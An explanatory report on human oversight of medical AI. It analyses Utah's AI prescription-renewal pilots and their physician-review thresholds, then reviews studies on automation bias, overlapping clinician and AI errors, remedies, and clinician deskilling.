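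The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. The signed agreement lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The office has since removed butalbital, which treats headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memo proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Patients on these drugs would have to see a physician after about 90 days, and a physician would review their treatment twice a year after that. Physicians would therefore stay involved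 with some of the riskier drugs even after they stopped checking each renewal.

### How review is supposed to shrink

In phase one, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, physicians still review every decision, but only after the prescription has gone out. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts differ on when each phase ends. The signed agreement assigned the first 250 patients to phase one and the next 1,000 to phase two. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a threshold of 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The office has since changed the condition to 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group, which matches that report, and it must also approve the move to phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription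 refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, but under the agreement sampling starts only in phase three.

The new condition makes phase one longer. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has advanced. The condition also prevents good results with allergy tablets from reducing physician review of blood thinners. However, the cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average only about six per drug.

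The agreement lists several performance measures, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold for any of them. The office therefore has wide discretion over when phase two begins.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 hypothetical requests.

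| Outcome | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal** | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agrees | 91% of the 720 | 655 |
| First objects, second finds renewal appropriate | 6% of the 720 | 43 |
| Neither finds renewal appropriate | 3% of the 720 | 22 |
| **AI escalates to a physician** | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician agrees with the escalation | 69% of the 280 | 193 |
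| Physician finds it overly cautious | 31% of the 280 | 87 |

If the real number of requests was 250, the true rate of agreement with the AI's renewals could plausibly be between about 86% and 94%. Even the upper end is below the 99.2% agreement on treatment plans that Doctronic reported when it applied to join the programme. That figure came from the company's own study of 500 urgent care cases, and planning urgent care treatment is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

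#### AI error or disagreement among doctors?

When the first physician objected, it was because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then considered the renewal appropriate in about two thirds of these cases (about 43 of 65). The published percentages are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from 59% to 74%.

The state sees this as ordinary disagreement among doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The percentages are consistent with that. If two equally strict physicians judge independently, and the first objects while the second approves in 6% of cases, the reverse should also happen in about 6%. The two would then agree with each other on 88% of the AI's renewals, slightly less often than one physician agrees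 with the AI.

By the same calculation, the state's figure of 97% looks generous. The state counted a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, and second physicians saw only the cases where the first had objected. If both had to approve, the figure would be about 85%.

Two physicians could also approve the same mistake, because they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, which might omit a new diagnosis of kidney disease that the patient hadn't mentioned, for example. According to the May memo, Surescripts records don't reliably include laboratory results, new diagnoses or notes from a visit at which a doctor stopped the drug. The office still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or have a free telehealth visit. It argued that doctors working through queues of renewal requests often have little information too,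 and that a strict requirement could shut out many of the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. The argument about access is reasonable, but the missing information makes the agreement rate an even poorer guide than usual to the share of AI errors that physicians catch.

The strongest evidence of AI error is the 3% of renewals (22 in the table) that neither physician found appropriate. In phase one, a physician can hold these back. In phase three, all 22 would go to the pharmacy, and the monthly sample would probably include only one or two of them.

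About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreements rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk. The ratings came from Doctronic's own analyses. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

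#### Tuning the system

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations physicians found overly cautious. If the AI had approved all 87 of those in the table, it would have renewed 81% of requests instead of 72%. But the tuned system might also approve some of the 193 requests that physicians thought the AI was right to escalate. Physicians would also have to review the tuned system's decisions, because they had agreed with those of a more cautious one. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned about this kind of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after its adoption and the change gets less scrutiny than the original tool did. The state told the public that it welcomes caution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it.

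#### Who the reviewers worked for

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which benefits if phase two begins. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that nobody planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one but does not appear to have published its results.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter from 11 of its 14 members. The board advises the state on medical licensing but learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who skip this step may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

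The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They also argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but the pilot is designed to end review of every renewal. The state said each later phase would begin only once the AI had proved safe in the phases before it, and that physicians would keep reviewing its decisions, by random sampling in phase three. It did not say what level of agreement would count as safe, but it invited the board to examine the agreement rates and escalations as they came in.

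The board and the office have since formed a working group, and members' concerns about particular drugs led to the safeguards in the May memo. The memo also proposed deleting a clause from Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Stanford Law School's summary raises a further problem that better software wouldn't solve. Doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in, and may then find other health problems. A patient who renews online could miss that visit, though the agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician.

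### Shorter thresholds for acne

Nolla Health's pilot began on 5 October 2026. Unlike Doctronic's, its AI can diagnose acne and issue new prescriptions, yet physicians reduce their review sooner. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), from Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

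The state's FAQ describes stricter conditions. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. Review can take place after a prescription is issued only once physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time over "hundreds of cases" and the AI has missed no "hard stops", the conditions that should make it refuse a patient or escalate the case.

Legion Health, which also runs a renewal pilot, must meet higher thresholds. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the rate at which physicians agree with Legion's AI to exceed 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000.

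| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals | Renewals | New acne prescriptions |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later review | 5–10% a month | Monthly sample | Weekly sample |
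| Agreement required | No published figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Nolla's shorter thresholds are defensible because its AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it must turn away or escalate minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. A poorly chosen acne cream will usually do less harm than a blood thinner the patient should have stopped taking. If two physicians judge every case independently, Nolla's pilot will also show how often the second disagrees with a prescription the first approved, which can't be measured from Doctronic's data.

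Doctronic's 91% is below both of the other companies' pass marks, and its 97% is below Legion's. But physicians can also meet a high pass mark by approving everything, and a company whose own physicians do the reviewing has little reason to discourage that. Nolla's rule on missed hard stops is a better kind of test because it counts a specific, dangerous error.

### Could 250 cases reveal a rare serious error?

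A review of 250 prescriptions would probably reveal an error that occurs once in 100 prescriptions, but not one that occurs once in 1,000. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one such error at the thresholds in the Doctronic and Nolla pilots. The last column uses the rule of three.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Error rate 1 in 100 | Error rate 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit if reviewers find none |
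|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 250 | 92% | 22% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Almost 100% | 71% | 0.24% |

If physicians recognise only half of the errors, the chance that 250 reviews reveal a one-in-1,000 error falls from 22% to 12%. The 250 reviews in each drug group together raise the chance of finding an error that could affect any drug, but only the 250 reviews of blood thinners can reveal an error specific to those drugs.

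Phase two therefore matters for safety because it adds many more cases while a physician still reviews each one. Its weakness is that the patient may take the drug before that review. For most of the drugs on the list, a physician who finds a mistake within a day or two can probably still prevent harm. In its reply to the board, the state promised review "soon after" the prescription goes out, but the agreement doesn't set a deadline.

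More reviews of the same kind would miss dangers that the AI's questions never uncovered. To find those, someone would have to compare a sample of approved renewals with patients' full medical records, or contact patients later, as researchers did in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. The agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harm it becomes aware of. The state could test the physicians by adding invented patients with known risks to their queue and counting how many of those renewals they stopped. Its plans for outside auditors include stress tests of the AI's safeguards but no such test of the reviewers.

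## How often clinicians notice when the AI is wrong: experiments with known errors

Utah's reviewing physicians can disagree with the AI, but we can't tell what share of its errors they catch without knowing which of its decisions were wrong. Most of the closed cases have the same problem. In an experiment, researchers can measure how well clinicians catch errors by choosing cases with an established answer, showing clinicians AI output known to be wrong, and counting how often the clinicians still get the case right.

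These experiments are less realistic than clinical practice. Participants know that they are in a study, and no patient is harmed if they are careless. Errors are also far more common than in a product on sale. If one output in 100 were wrong, a clinician who read 50 cases would probably see no errors, so researchers include many more, in some studies in up to half of the cases.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

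In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had prepared but the radiologists believed came from an AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a grade on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The last column of the table applies the reported accuracy to those 40.

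| Who decides | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Errors in 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |
| Nobody (suggestions stand) | 100% | 0% | 12 |

The catch rate was thus about 20% for the least experienced radiologists and 46% for the most experienced. A radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category counts as having missed the error, so some radiologists noticed more errors than these figures suggest.

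All three groups also got nearly a fifth of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was right. As a result, only the very experienced radiologists made fewer errors than the suggestions contained, and the difference was slight. The count includes some errors that would not change a woman's care, such as rating a mammogram "negative" instead of "benign".

Inexperienced radiologists were especially swayed when the suggested category was too high, an error that causes needless tests rather than missed cancers. Their average bias score in these cases was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

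The radiologists never read these mammograms without suggestions, so the table can't show how much of the fall from 80% to 20% was caused by bad advice. Correct suggestions probably raised the 80%, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. The experiment does clearly show that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

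*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations, once with AI prompts and once without. For the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Out of 100 such cancers, the readers would have missed about 29 even without the AI. They missed roughly another 32 because of the AI and caught the other 39. Their eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong.

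The readers saw an unmarked image, with no wrong suggestion to reject. MASAI has not measured this danger. But the eye-tracking study is small, and its designers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the drop may differ in size in ordinary screening.

### Why a pathology trial looks so much better

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PulmoFoundation, a model that classifies slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists, four senior and four junior, each diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without it. They were right 83.2% of the time alone and 91.7% with the model.

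The 91.7% is an average over all of the model's real predictions, good and bad. Such an average can be high even when clinicians catch few errors, if the model is rarely wrong. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and inexperienced radiologists caught 20% of those errors. They were right on about 62% of the 40 mammograms. If only 2% of the suggestions had been wrong, the same radiologists, with the same catch rate, would have been right on about 78%.

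In the trial, pathologists using the model were wrong in about 437 of 5,264 readings, compared with about 884 without it. They therefore followed a wrong prediction into a wrong diagnosis at most about 437 times, and the help from correct predictions clearly outweighed the harm from wrong ones. These averages are consistent with pathologists catching either a low or a high share of the model's errors.

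The tasks also differed. Two of the pathologists' four tasks had only two possible answers, such as benign or malignant. BI-RADS has more categories, so a suggestion can move a radiologist up or down by one without seeming absurd. Expertise explains less of the difference in results, because half of the pathologists were junior and even very experienced radiologists missed most of the wrong suggestions.

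The source of the errors probably has the opposite effect. Researchers can plant an error on an easy case, where a careful reader should notice it, while a real model is more likely to go wrong on ambiguous slides, where the pathologist is also unsure. The results therefore most likely differ because Dratsch and colleagues looked at the wrong suggestions separately, while the pathology trial averaged over all predictions. The contrast does not show that pathologists are better than radiologists at resisting bad advice.

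PulmoFoundation also increased agreement among the pathologists, from 0.55 to 0.76 after correcting for chance. This is welcome when the model is right, but when it is wrong, a second opinion may repeat the first pathologist's mistake if both have seen the model's prediction.

### Doctors given a misleading chatbot

Written advice from a chatbot poses a different problem, because it comes with reasons and can sound confident. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to question their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

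Half of the doctors got all six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of them. Participants could choose whether to use the chatbot, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given unaltered AI advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors given partly faulty advice. Scores for the quality of their reasoning were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 18 percentage points for diagnosis and 14 for reasoning.

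These averages understate the effect of a planted error, since half of the advice in the affected group was sound. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they were right on about 62% of the faulty ones, or 54% using the adjusted gap. Doctors who never looked at the chatbot's advice could not be misled by it. If they made up 30% of the group and were right 90.5% of the time, the doctors who did look were right on only about half of the faulty cases. This is a rough estimate from a small trial, but it suggests that trained doctors who looked at a clearly wrong chatbot answer missed the error about half the time.

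#### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

The Pakistani trial had no group working without AI, so its 90.5% includes any help that correct advice gave. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without visible AI advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctor saw the suggestions only in some, chosen at random. The researchers therefore knew what the assistant would have suggested in the others.

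The assistant helped overall. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations when doctors could see its suggestions and 62.3% when they couldn't. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first, but so did 38.8% of those who couldn't.

Without the comparison in which the AI's suggestions were hidden, the whole 55.8% would have looked like automation bias. The comparison suggests that about 70% of those matching errors would have happened anyway. The odds of matching the AI's error were 2.08 times as high with the suggestions visible, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 5.19, so the remaining 17 percentage points could be due to chance. The doctors also had no reference material, which probably made the AI look more useful than it would in a real clinic. The study's listed affiliations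 include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

In another simulation, with 223 health professionals, incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below what participants achieved unaided, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026). So wrong advice can itself do harm, even if difficult cases account for part of the apparent effect in other studies.

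#### Bad advice from people, and good advice ignored

Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be physicians' ordinary willingness to take advice when they are unsure.

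Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. Together with the Pakistani trial, it suggests that simply telling doctors to trust the AI less would lead them to follow less bad advice but also less good advice, and that telling them to trust it more would do the opposite.

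### When the clinician and the AI make the same mistake

Even a reviewer with no automation bias can't catch an error they would have made on their own. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) therefore argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that hospitals should ask how often their clinicians and an AI fail on the same cases, as well as how accurate the AI is.

In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinicians are wrong in 80, only the AI is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinicians make 95 errors in total and the AI makes 75. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (9.5% × 7.5% × 1,000), which is about half the 15 in the example.

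The number of shared errors sets a ceiling on the catch rate. If seeing the AI's answer neither helps nor misleads the clinician, then

highest catch rate = 1 − (shared errors ÷ AI errors)

The table keeps the clinicians' 95 errors fixed. Its second row is the example from Amoei and colleagues, and the others vary it.

| Situation | AI errors | Shared errors | Highest catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
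| Independent errors | 75 | 7 | 91% |
| Some overlap | 75 | 15 | 80% |
| Heavy overlap | 75 | 60 | 20% |
| Some overlap, better AI | 25 | 15 | 40% |

When the clinicians' errors overlap heavily with the AI's, they can correct only 15 of its 75 errors, even though their overall skill is the same as before. An evaluation that reports only the accuracy of the clinicians and of the AI would not show this difference.

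The last row is the most awkward for anyone who relies on human review. The improved AI no longer makes 50 of the errors that clinicians would have spotted, so patients are better off. But most of the remaining errors are hard to spot, so the highest possible catch rate falls from 80% to 40%. The reviewer does the same amount of work but now corrects at most 10 errors per 1,000 cases, down from 60.

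#### How much overlap there is

Overlapping errors seem to be common where the cases are hard. Amoei and colleagues cite research on screening mammography in which the lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. They also describe a 1986 software experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than expected by chance, because some inputs were hard for everyone.

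Some evidence also favours human review. In a comparison on 2,133 written cases, physicians' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other. A doctor may therefore be a better check on a chatbot than a second chatbot would be.

A study of chest pain illustrates the worst case, in which the AI makes the same mistake as the clinician. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient whose symptoms called for aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Only 12% chose that answer at first, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days. The GPT-4 advice used in the study helped many of the physicians correct themselves. But when the researchers tried the same case on ChatGPT in May 2024, it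 sometimes recommended the stress test. That advice would have confirmed the mistake most of these physicians had made and given them no reason to question it.

#### Measuring it before use

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital run an audit before it adopts a tool. Clinicians record their diagnosis without seeing the AI's, and the AI makes its own from the same information. The hospital then compares both with an established answer and separately counts the errors made only by the clinician, only by the AI, and by both. To their knowledge, nobody has published such a count for a language model on a hospital's own cases.

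The audit would need a very large number of cases. The proposal is to reject a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. At the error rates in the example, an AI whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, because shared errors are rare and their number varies a lot by chance. Few hospitals could establish the right answer for 20,000 cases. A smaller audit could still detect heavy overlap like that in the table's third row, which is the kind that matters most.

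### Remedies

#### Explanations

Having the AI explain its answer might help clinicians see where its reasoning goes wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in place rather than planting errors.

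| What radiologists saw | GPT-4 correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (top of list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The changes are relative to the group without AI, and only the last is statistically significant. The ranges in the final column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

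Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, much the same as those who saw only its answer. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, though this also removed many of the cases in which the AI could have made a difference. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct answers.

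The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists usually gave it as their own, although the correct one was further down the list in three of the seven cases. However, the formats were wrong on different cases, and four to seven wrong cases per format are too few for a firm comparison. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without the AI, as the Spanish doctors did.

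In a review of the wider literature, Liu and colleagues report that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Sánchez's review adds that many explanations are approximations produced after the fact and may not match how the software reached its answer. An explanation is most useful when it points to something the clinician can check quickly, such as the mark Paige Prostate puts on a slide. If checking the explanation takes as much work as making the diagnosis, a busy doctor will probably skip it.

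#### Training and accountability

All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken the AI course, and planted errors still misled them, so such training is not a sufficient safeguard. The training may have helped them catch far more errors, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no untrained group.

In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America, Thomas Dratsch suggested other measures, including showing how probable each output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. His mammography experiment did not test any of these. Feeling accountable could also make clinicians afraid to overrule the AI.

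#### Warnings about particular answers

Evidence is stronger for warnings on doubtful answers than for general advice to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians each evaluated six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating coloured red, amber or green.

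Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three faulty cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The trial tested the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The warnings may work less well on real errors than on planted ones. The researchers based each rating on the average judgement of three other language models, which could fairly easily spot an error that a person had inserted into ChatGPT's answer. ChatGPT's own errors are harder to catch because language models tend to share mistakes. If all three models shared the error, the wrong answer would get a green light, and a physician who had learned to rely on the colours might check it less carefully than if there were no light. A trial using ChatGPT's own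 errors could settle this.

#### Forming an opinion first

Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that the two stay independent. Paige Prostate and the German PRAIM study's safety net both work this way. Whatever its effect on bias, this order gives the hospital a record of the clinician's first judgement, so it can see who changed their mind and in which direction.

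It is less clear whether answering before seeing the AI's advice helps clinicians catch more of its errors. In the chest pain study, all the physicians answered before they saw or consulted GPT-4, and this did not stop many of them from changing their answers afterwards. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. But Goh and colleagues planted no errors, and physicians this willing to change their answers may be just as willing to give up a correct one when the advice is wrong. In one of DermaSensor's studies, physicians who had already decided to refer a cancer reversed that decision 49 times after seeing the device's result.

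To isolate the effect of the order, researchers would have to give clinicians the same planted errors and vary only whether they answer before seeing the AI's answer. Teaching medical students a related technique, stopping to consider alternatives before settling on a diagnosis, did not reduce errors in a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite.

The AI also should not see the clinician's opinion first. In 58 sampled cases from another randomised trial, a language model listed all the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after seeing them, but in 3% when it answered first. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis when asking a chatbot for a second opinion may largely get their own opinion back.

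#### After the clinician objects

Catching an error helps only if a better answer replaces it. The simple formula for review assumes that the clinician supplies that answer, but a busy clinician may instead tell the AI to try again. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. They replayed patients' records to AI systems in stages and selected 150 points where physicians judged that a system had made its first error. From each point, they let the system continue after a bare instruction to reconsider, or after a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it.

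The bare instruction resolved 24.8% of the errors and the detailed correction 73.6%. However, within the next two stages the AI made a new potentially unsafe decision in 19.7% of cases after the bare instruction and in 30.2% after the detailed correction. Reviewers who send work back to an AI therefore need to read the whole new version, including the parts that were fine before. A "reject" button with no room for a reason is also weak oversight if the same AI then produces the replacement.

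### Does unaided skill decline?

Clinicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on how well they would do without the AI. If that skill fades with disuse, they could catch a smaller share of errors over the years, even if they remain sceptical of the software. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

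#### The Polish study

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published results from four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. They compared only colonoscopies performed without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89).

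If the software caused the fall, the doctors missed an adenoma in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier. But the study was not randomised, and season, general trends or a change in the mix of patients could also have played a part. Once the centres had the software, they did only some of their examinations without it. If staff tended to use it for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find, and the detection rate would have dropped without any loss of skill.

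Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. A change in behaviour seems at least as plausible. For example, doctors may search less actively because they are used to a program doing part of the searching. That would still harm patients when the program is off, but it might be quicker to reverse.

#### The Norwegian trial

A larger study from Norway found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the number of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

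| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The odds ratios adjust for differences between endoscopists but not between patients. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but most of the part of that gain they seemed to keep afterwards disappears once the comparison accounts for who did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. All three had found polyps less often than the group's average before they had the software, so they lowered the final average less than if they had done more examinations. The odds ratio for this group could still mask a slight decline, because its patients in the final phase were older and fewer had inflammatory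 bowel disease, and both differences make polyps more likely.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For experienced endoscopists, the Norwegian interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, only slightly smaller than the fall in Poland. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the software altogether in the last phase, whereas the Polish centres had it in routine use, so the Polish doctors may have been switching between working with and without it. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may therefore never have come to depend on it, in which case stopping would have had little effect on their performance.

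The Norwegian measure counts only growths of at least 5 mm, so it could also miss part of a decline if doctors become less watchful for smaller ones. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, with the gain concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including those of 5 mm or less.

The trial also had no group that never used the software. The inexperienced doctors gained practice over about two years, which could have hidden a loss of skill, although time since a doctor's first colonoscopy in the study had no significant effect on detection.

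Neither study measured how often endoscopists notice a polyp that the software has failed to mark. Endoscopists could remain fully skilled at working without the software and still overlook unmarked polyps when using it, as the breast-screening readers overlooked unmarked cancers. Researchers could test this by showing endoscopists recorded examinations with some of the software's marks removed, once before they start using the software and again a year later.
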